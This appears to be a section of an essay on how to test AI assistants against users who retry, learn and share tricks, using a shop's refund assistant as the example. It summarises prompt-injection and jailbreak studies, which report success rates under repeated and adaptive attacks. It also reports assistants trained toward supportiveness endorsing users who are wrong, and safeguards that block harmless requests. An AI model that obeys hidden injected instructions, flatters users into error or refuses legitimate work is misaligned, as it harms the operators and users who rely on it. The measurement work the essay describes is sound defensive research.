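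Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. When the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model endorsed things it should have corrected about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. An operator can therefore avoid some of the harm by changing the judge's instructions, but only if it checks whether rewarding supportiveness has taught the model to agree with people who are wrong.

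## How to test an assistant against users who learn

Most tests of AI assistants are static. The tester writes a set of requests in advance, sends each one to the assistant and reports the share of replies that went wrong. A static test can't show what happens when users come back, remember what worked and tell other people. If the tester sends each request only once, the test doesn't even show what happens when one person repeats a request. In an adaptive test, the tester uses each reply to change the next request, much as a user does after a refusal.

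### Why a single failure rate is not enough

Suppose a shop's assistant approves 1% of the refund requests it should refuse. If every try succeeds independently with chance p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a refund. But the assistant could also always approve 1% of requests and always refuse the rest. Someone who repeats one request then has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, however often she tries. The table also includes a case in between.

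| Out of 100 undeserved requests | Success after 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Ten succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test that sends each request once gives 1% in every row, so the operator has to repeat the requests to find out which row describes its assistant. The repair depends on the row, because in the last there is one request to fix, while in the first the whole assistant is slightly unreliable.

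Someone who switches to a new request after each failure does equally well in all three rows. If she picks requests at random, each try has a 1% chance of success, and she has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives formulas for both kinds of user. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). The chance of at least one success in n tries at the same request is then

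1 − B(α, β + n)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average is again 1% and the formula simplifies to n/(99 + n), so 100 tries succeed 50% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models attempted maths problems many times. On any one problem, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, because some had tiny success rates.

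Anthropic's July 2026 report on its Claude Opus 5 model gives a good example. Attackers tried to influence the model by hiding instructions in material it read, with 200 tries at each scenario. Without extra safeguards, 0.56% of tries succeeded when the model was writing code and 0.54% when it was operating a computer. These successes came from 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer scenarios, so about 15 of the 200 tries at that one scenario must have succeeded. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about two thirds of them in each test would have had at least one successful try.

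A few repeats may not reveal such differences. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100, so the simple formula works fairly well for ten tries but badly for 100.

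Repeated attempts matter for honest users too. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model never fully passed 6 of the tasks and passed the other 19 only some of the time. A customer of such an assistant would soon learn to ask again after a failure, and the operator might mistake her persistence for gaming.

The formula also assumes that users don't learn. Suppose a user's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure. After ten tries, she has a 43% chance of having succeeded, compared with 9.6% if her chance had stayed at 1%. But repetition can also greatly increase the chance of success without any learning. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to an old, small model, Llama 2-7B. On a single try, a language model acting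 as judge counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. To measure learning, a test therefore needs a comparison in which someone resends the same words.

### When users share a trick

A trick does more damage the longer it works and the more people know it. Suppose 10,000 people hear of a trick and 2% of them use it once each day. They will use it 1,400 times if the operator takes seven days to fix it, but only 200 times if the fix takes one day. A test before release would give the same failure rate in both cases.

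A fast repair matters even more while word of the trick is spreading. If the number of people who know it starts at 10,000 and doubles every day, a repair that takes seven days allows 25,400 uses, and one that takes four days allows 3,000. To estimate these numbers, an operator has to know how fast users pass on tricks and how fast its staff can respond, neither of which a failure rate measures.

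### How much static tests flatter an assistant

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. The original tests had mostly reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%. For each case, at least one human competitor succeeded, though this doesn't show how likely any one person was to succeed. The competition had more than 500 participants, who were deliberately looking for weaknesses.

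*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of cases. The static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers only 40, which the researchers chose because they were vulnerable. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap remains.

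Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested fixed disguises and adaptive attacks using the same 7,826 harmful requests. Against Claude Opus 4.8, fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts and the strongest adaptive method in 8.5%. These rates don't reflect equal effort, because an adaptive "attempt" could include several tries. But an operator that had tested only fixed disguises would have thought the model almost impossible to fool.

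Franco also found that two kinds of attack succeeded more often after an update, rising from 2.72% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 to 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. But he had also switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds, so the comparison can't separate a weaker defence from a stronger attacker. Testing both versions in the same weeks with the same attackers would have separated the two.

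Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes inviting readers of a technology forum to trick an AI agent by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded, according to Willison (2026). If all the attempts were equally likely to work, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%, which still allows up to 500 successes in a million attempts. People also had little chance to learn, since they made only three attempts each on average. Irarrázaval thinks 20 emails in a patient exchange are more dangerous than 20 variations sent at once.

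Most of these tests measure whether determined attackers can get through, and they often give the attackers unusual advantages. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A shop needs to measure instead how many ordinary customers get through, how soon, and how many others they tell.

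### A six-week test with ordinary users

The shop could run such a test on a copy of its refund assistant, with invented orders and a few hundred paid testers. It would first decide what counts as success, preferably something a computer can check, such as a refund in the shop's records that the rules don't allow. Results can vary widely with the check used. One attack method in the study by Nguyen and colleagues succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% if a language model judged whether the reply was useful.

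The shop would then recruit ordinary adults and assign them to groups at random. Some would get orders that don't qualify for a refund and earn $5 for each refund they obtained anyway. Others would play honest customers and earn $5 for each refund the shop owed them. The shop wouldn't tell the assistant which group a customer was in.

Testers need a reason to keep trying, because someone who earns the same whether or not she succeeds may give up after one refusal. But paying for success shows only whether people can trick the assistant, not whether they would choose to. To estimate that, a third group could get a mixture of valid and invalid orders, with the same payments and no suggestion to trick the assistant. The share who claimed refunds for invalid orders would give a better idea of how common gaming might be, though people may behave less honestly with an invented shop than with a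 real one.

Large experiments of this kind are practical. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed an online game in which players try to make an assistant reveal a password. A player proves success by entering the password, so nobody has to judge the replies. In just over five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 messages. To make the comparisons fair, the researchers randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three uses for the assistant, and put the intermediate defences in random order.

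The hardest level combined several defences. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it beat it, depending on what the assistant was used for. They had all beaten the defences at the intermediate levels to get there, so they were presumably some of the best players, and the share among all players would have been lower. The models are old now, and guessing a password in a game isn't much like asking for a refund. The study is mainly useful here as an example of how to recruit and randomise people on a large scale.

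People also make repeated attempts when they aren't trying to break anything. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 2,059 online participants tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned them different models and analysed only those who submitted at least ten prompts. The generator had no memory of earlier attempts, and participants knew this, so any learning had to be their own.

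For the refund test, participants would return once a week for six weeks. The researchers could then see whether someone who found a trick in the first week used it sooner in the second. The published surveys of phone menus can't show this. Participants would also have time between sessions to forget things, get bored and think of new ideas, as customers do.

Half of the testers trying to get undeserved refunds would work alone, and the other half would share tips on private message boards with 15 members each. The shop would need several boards, because people on the same board copy each other and don't provide independent evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With 150 people in groups of 15 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 3.8, so the 150 provide about as much information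 as 39 people working alone.

At the start of the fourth week, the shop would update the assistant for half the boards and half the people working alone, and leave the rest on the old version. If success fell equally in both groups, the update wasn't the cause. The shop would also give the new version to some new recruits. If experienced testers did better with it than these recruits, some of what they had learned still worked after the update.

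Three hundred people who each attended six half-hour sessions would work 900 hours, which would cost $13,500 at $15 an hour, plus the payments for refunds and the researchers' time. A company that supplies assistants to hundreds of shops could justify that expense, though a small shop couldn't.

### What to record

The first measure is how many attempts and how many minutes each tester needs to get a first undeserved refund. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports the number of attempts for a contest in which teams tried to influence an AI email assistant. Against three defences, teams needed an average of 89, 159 and 506 attempts before their first success. The standard deviations were around 426, 519 and 948, so a few very persistent teams must have raised the averages greatly, and a median would describe a typical team better.

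Those averages include only teams that succeeded. Suppose five testers succeed after ten tries each, and five others give up after 100. The average among those who succeeded is ten tries, but half the testers never succeeded. The fairest summary is a curve showing the share of all testers who have succeeded after each number of tries. For another test, Anthropic reports points on such a curve at one, ten and 15 tries. Attackers of Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% of the time within 15.

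To measure how tricks spread, the researchers would record when each one first appeared on a message board, how many members tried it in the following days, and how often it worked for them, since a trick that needs its inventor's skill may fail for everyone else. When users compete, researchers should also vary the share of users who try a trick, because the benefit of adding a sentence to a résumé vanished once most candidates had done so.

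Time to repair runs from a trick's first success until it stops working. It includes the time the shop's staff take to notice the trick, so the researchers shouldn't tell them about it. The staff can check a repair by replaying the successful conversation against the current assistant, but one failed replay is weak evidence that the trick has stopped working. If the trick still works 20% of the time, a single replay has an 80% chance of failing, while the chance that 20 replays all fail is about 1%.

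### Measuring the cost to honest users

An assistant that refuses every refund can't be tricked into giving one, so the test also has to measure how often honest customers get the refund they are owed, how long it takes them and how many give up. The shop should check its records to see whether the refund was paid, just as lenders can check later defaults and schools can test pupils without the tutor. If it only counted conversations that ended without a member of staff, customers who gave up would count as successes, which is also the problem with the containment rate.

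Small error rates add up for honest users, as they do for people trying to trick the assistant. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages, and the errors are independent, 18% of honest 20-message conversations will have at least one wrong block. Pfister and colleagues therefore measured the share of honest sessions that finished without a block. They also found that strict instructions made the assistant's answers to honest users shorter, even when nothing was blocked. A shorter answer isn't always worse, but a count of refusals wouldn't show the change.

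Pfister and colleagues combine security and usefulness in one score,

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR,

where Q measures security, R measures usefulness to honest users, and λ is the weight the operator gives to usefulness. Suppose one version of the assistant stops 90% of attackers and lets 95% of honest customers finish, while another stops 97% and lets 80% finish. With λ = 0.5, the first version wins by 92.5 to 88.5. With λ = 0.1, the second wins by 95.3 to 90.5. Neither weight is correct in general. A shop that might lose $20 should care more about its honest customers than a bank that might lose somebody's savings.

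Limits on repeated attempts have a similar drawback. Pfister and colleagues calculated that ending a session after three suspicious messages would stop 75% of the attacks that all their separate defences had missed. But the same rule would cut off honest users with unusual questions. The researchers made the honest sessions in this calculation by stringing together single messages, so real customers who rephrase a question after being blocked might reach the limit more often or less often than calculated.

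An operator also has to measure the complete system, because adding up the errors of its parts can be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) estimated from the separate parts of one system that it would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the complete system refused 83%.

Developers knowingly accept some of these drawbacks. Anthropic writes in its report on Fable 5.1 that its safeguards will keep blocking some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Requests that Fable 5's safeguards flagged went to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June 2026 commentary by the blogger Zvi, estimates that this happened to about 5% of ordinary requests. It argues that this is acceptable because the realistic alternative was to use the weaker model all the time.

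Honest users may also want to know when a safeguard has affected their answer. Zvi quotes Anthropic's explanation that it at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards because a visible one has to be robust against probing, and a hidden one was quicker to release. Anthropic then called this the "wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. Researchers could show half the testers a notice whenever a safeguard acts, then compare how much faster those testers learn to get around the safeguard with how much time the notice saves honest users.

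### Whether simulated users can replace people

Language models can play customers at any hour for very little money, so developers often use them as testers. But they may be easier to deal with than real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 airline and shopping tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated users. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

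The simulated users gave the assistant more information at once than people did and rarely got annoyed. With GPT-4o playing the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When researchers told one model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

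How simulated users react to being contradicted matters especially when testing an assistant under pressure. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's view. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

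That simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of the assistant's correct positions and 49% of the incorrect ones, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. Suppose an assistant challenges 100 people and is right in 80 cases. Simulated users would dispute about 17 of the 80 correct challenges and 10 of the 20 incorrect ones, while real users would dispute about 15 and 5. An assistant that always gave in would correct twice as many of its errors with simulated users as with real ones, so the test would make giving in look much more sensible than it is.

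Huang also tested another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude, and these reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did. An operator therefore has to check the particular simulator it plans to use.

Simulating how people learn is harder. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against two programs that followed simple rules. People beat both programs overall. The models did better than people against one program but lost to the other, which was just as predictable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that changing a model's settings could partly reproduce the variety of human choices, but not the strategic thinking behind them. Simulated users could therefore succeed at a realistic rate in the first week but still learn faster or slower than real users, or learn different tricks.

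Updating the assistant during a test creates another difficulty, because simulated users have to respond to the new version as people would. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded sessions with coding agents and tests whether they respond appropriately to a different agent. Its simulator did this better than the others tested. But none of these experiments shows whether simulated users would remember a trick for weeks or pass it on as people do.

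Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many assistants, then giving people a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether both methods rank the assistants in the same order. In the refund test, simulated customers could try thousands of routine requests first, so that paid human testers wouldn't spend hours finding obvious faults.

### Monitoring after release

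Even a good test involves far fewer people than use a popular assistant. If a failure happens once in a million conversations, a test with 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of finding it, but an assistant that handles a million conversations a day will produce about one a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with up to a thousand times as many requests. This helps with failures that resemble the test requests, but it can't account for tricks that users invent after release.

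The operator also can't rely on complaints, because a customer who loses money will probably report it but one who gets an undeserved refund won't. Staff can find both kinds of error through a random audit of conversations. They should also check a sample of the conversations that automated detectors flag, because serious cases are rare and a random sample would contain few of them.

Suppose detectors flag 10,000 of a million conversations. Staff check 500 of the flagged ones and find that 30% involve a real trick, which suggests 3,000 cases in total. They also check 5,000 unflagged conversations and find five cases, which suggests another 990 among all 990,000 unflagged conversations. The estimated total is about 4,000, or 0.4% of conversations, and the detectors missed about a quarter of them. The estimate of missed cases is rough, because finding five in the sample is consistent with a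 true number from about 300 to 2,300. But an operator that checked only flagged conversations would not know that it was missing any.

Audits need a fixed definition of failure. Franco had five language models judge the same 6,840 suspected successes, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. An operator that replaced the strictest of these judges with the most lenient could see its measured failure rate fall by more than two thirds without changing the assistant. Franco counted a case only if at least four judges agreed, and kept all their verdicts so that others could apply a different rule. An operator could also keep a sample of old conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and have any new judge reassess them.

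Reports should give both the number of failures and the failure rate, because a growing service can have more failures each month while its failure rate falls, as with hidden text in résumés. The operator can use the count to estimate how many people it may have to compensate, but the rate is a better guide to whether the assistant has improved.

### Objections to testing this way

Few users look for tricks, but many more could end up using them, because thousands of people can copy a trick that one person discovers. Low rates of gaming, such as the roughly 1% of résumés that contain hidden text or the estimated 0.35% of messages in one large collection that tried to override an assistant's rules, are therefore a poor guide to how many people will use a trick once it spreads.

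The objection is stronger as an argument against strict defences. Suppose 100 of a shop's 100,000 customers each trick it out of $20, a loss of $2,000. A stricter check stops them all but wrongly refuses 1% of the 10,000 customers who are owed a refund. The shop saves $2,000 but angers 100 honest customers, some of whom will shop elsewhere. It might do better to accept the loss. The test I've described would give the shop the numbers it needs to decide.

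Static tests are cheap and quick, and their results are easy to compare because every assistant gets the same requests. Human testers differ, and they may find a trick for one assistant by luck. Static tests are therefore worth keeping as a first check, since there is no need to recruit 300 people to find faults in an assistant that fails on well-known tricks. They are also the best way to check that old tricks haven't started working again. But two assistants can do equally well on a fixed list of tricks and differ greatly in how quickly people find tricks that aren't on it.

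Long studies may be out of date when they finish. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so a six-week test and its analysis could take longer than the tested version lasts. An operator can avoid this by recruiting continuously. If 50 people join each week and each stays for six weeks, about 300 are taking part at any time. When the operator releases an update, it can give the new version to a random half of them and compare newcomers with people who have had five weeks to learn the old version.
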